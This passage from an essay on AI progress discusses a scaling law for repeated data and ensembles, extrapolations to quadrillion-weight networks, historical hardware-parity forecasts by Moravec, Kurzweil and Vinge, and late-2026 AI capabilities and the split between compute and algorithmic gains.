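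In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (November 2026), Vegesna, Baron and colleagues drew a much bolder conclusion. They count each synapse as a weight, which gives a person 100 trillion weights for 200 million tokens, or 500,000 weights per token. Chinchilla's rule gives one weight for every 20 tokens, a ratio 10 million times smaller. They suggest that closing this gap may be an important step towards human data efficiency.

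Their evidence is a scaling law for repeated data, from a paper led by Baron:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*UR*)^β + *P*(*R* − 1)^δ(*N*/*U*^γ)^κ − *F*(1 − 1/*M*)^μ/(*N*^ν*U*^ε*R*^ρ)

- *U* is the number of distinct tokens, and *R* is the number of passes over them.
- *N* is the number of weights in each network, and *M* is the number of networks in the ensemble.
- The first three terms are those of the 2022 law, except that repeated tokens count as text seen.
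- The fourth term is the penalty for overfitting. It is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and the size of the network.
- The last term is the gain from ensembling. It is zero for one network and approaches a ceiling as more are added.
- The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their runs.

The researchers also fitted rules for how learning rate and weight decay should change with network size, the amount of text and the number of passes over it. They tested those rules with up to 16 times the computation used in the fit, and the measured loss was within 0.01 of the best they could find. Their measurements also showed that the best network size for a fixed body of text grows with the available computation.

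The quadrillion-weight networks in the title are an extrapolation. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times Grok 4's computation, the law gives a recommended size of about 1.75 quadrillion weights, spread across an ensemble. That is about 7,000 times Chinchilla's 250 billion. Nobody has trained anything like this, and small errors in the fitted exponents could change the recommended size enormously.

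Even if the recommendation is right, such a network might not learn as efficiently as a person. The largest reduction in training data measured on text so far is about 13-fold. That would cut a model's needs from 30 trillion tokens to 2.3 trillion, still more than 11,000 times the number of words a person encounters in childhood. The comparison with people also rests on a single example, the human brain, which differs from a transformer in much more than size.

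A related idea in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) is that brains generalise well because they are extremely oversized for the little data they receive and learn in unusually large steps. Training a network of several trillion weights in this way would test the idea, which Gwern rates "unlikely" to be correct.

These experiments are some of the best support for the size objection. When text is limited, a larger network or collection of networks can learn things that a small network can't learn from more passes over the same text, however fast its hardware is.

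### Forecasts tied to parity

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge all predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computer hardware would match the brain, so their forecasts are a test of the argument from faster components.

In 1976 Moravec thought that engineers could make up computers' millionfold shortfall within a decade. He compared the problem to early flight, when inventors struggled with weak engines. He argued that "with enough power anything will fly", and that people can work out the aerodynamics afterwards. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he predicted human-level AI in about 2010, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's 2021 essay against such forecasts. Ten years after the book, Moravec expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

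Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain, at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, by around 2020. He expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

When hardware matched the brain depends on the estimate of the brain's speed and on the machine. The fastest supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005 and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ in 2008, while single chips reached those speeds in 2017 and about 2022. The hardware Kurzweil predicted is late. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 that cost about $1,600, does less than a hundredth of his 10¹⁶ operations per second in ordinary arithmetic.

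AI in 2005 was nowhere near human level. That year a robot car won a race across the Nevada desert for the first time, by following a marked route. In 2008 no program could reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs. The hardware Moravec had forecast for 2010 was available by then, but AI had still not reached human-level intelligence.

Part of the reason is that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a mind. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, attributes to Yudkowsky the criticism that Moravec ignored the training phase. A machine that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take almost 19 years to train Chinchilla and 16,000 years to train Grok 4. A builder who wants results in a few months, and wants to try many designs, needs hardware hundreds or thousands of times faster than parity.

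Moravec did give a better argument for computing power in his 1976 essay. He wrote that faster machines would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, instead of trying to find efficient ones by thought alone. Much of deep learning's progress has come from such experiments.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Vinge's period has four years left, and his forecast looks much better than it did in 2010. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes the proof and a computer-checked version. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. In December Anthropic published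 a five-page paper in which its model Claude built a counterexample that answered the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The Spanish site Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

The same generation of models still makes mistakes that people rarely make. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with errors on text.

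The exam understates how reliable models are in ordinary use, because the researchers started from questions that some model had already got wrong. It still raises doubts about the parity forecasts, because Moravec based his whole estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, and machines with far more power than he thought necessary still have trouble with simple pictures. Extra speed won't easily fix this if more reasoning about an image can't recover what the network failed to detect in it.

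Hardware clearly mattered, since developers could not have trained these models on the computers of 2008. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses estimates from Epoch AI, which include some projections, to put the yearly growth in training computation at 3.6-fold and the yearly gain from better methods at 3.0-fold. Over six years these compound to about 2,200-fold and 730-fold. Measured in doublings, hardware and the money to buy it contributed slightly more than half of the combined gain.

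"Better methods" includes better data as well as better design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by training small models with every combination of public designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The early collection came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while later ones drew on the whole web and used trained programs to pick the most useful pages.

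The largest of these experiments used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's total. Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for big models, which have room for lower-quality material. They also warn against concluding that design was unimportant. Many design changes did little for small models but kept large ones from breaking down during training. These changes therefore determined how much hardware developers could use.
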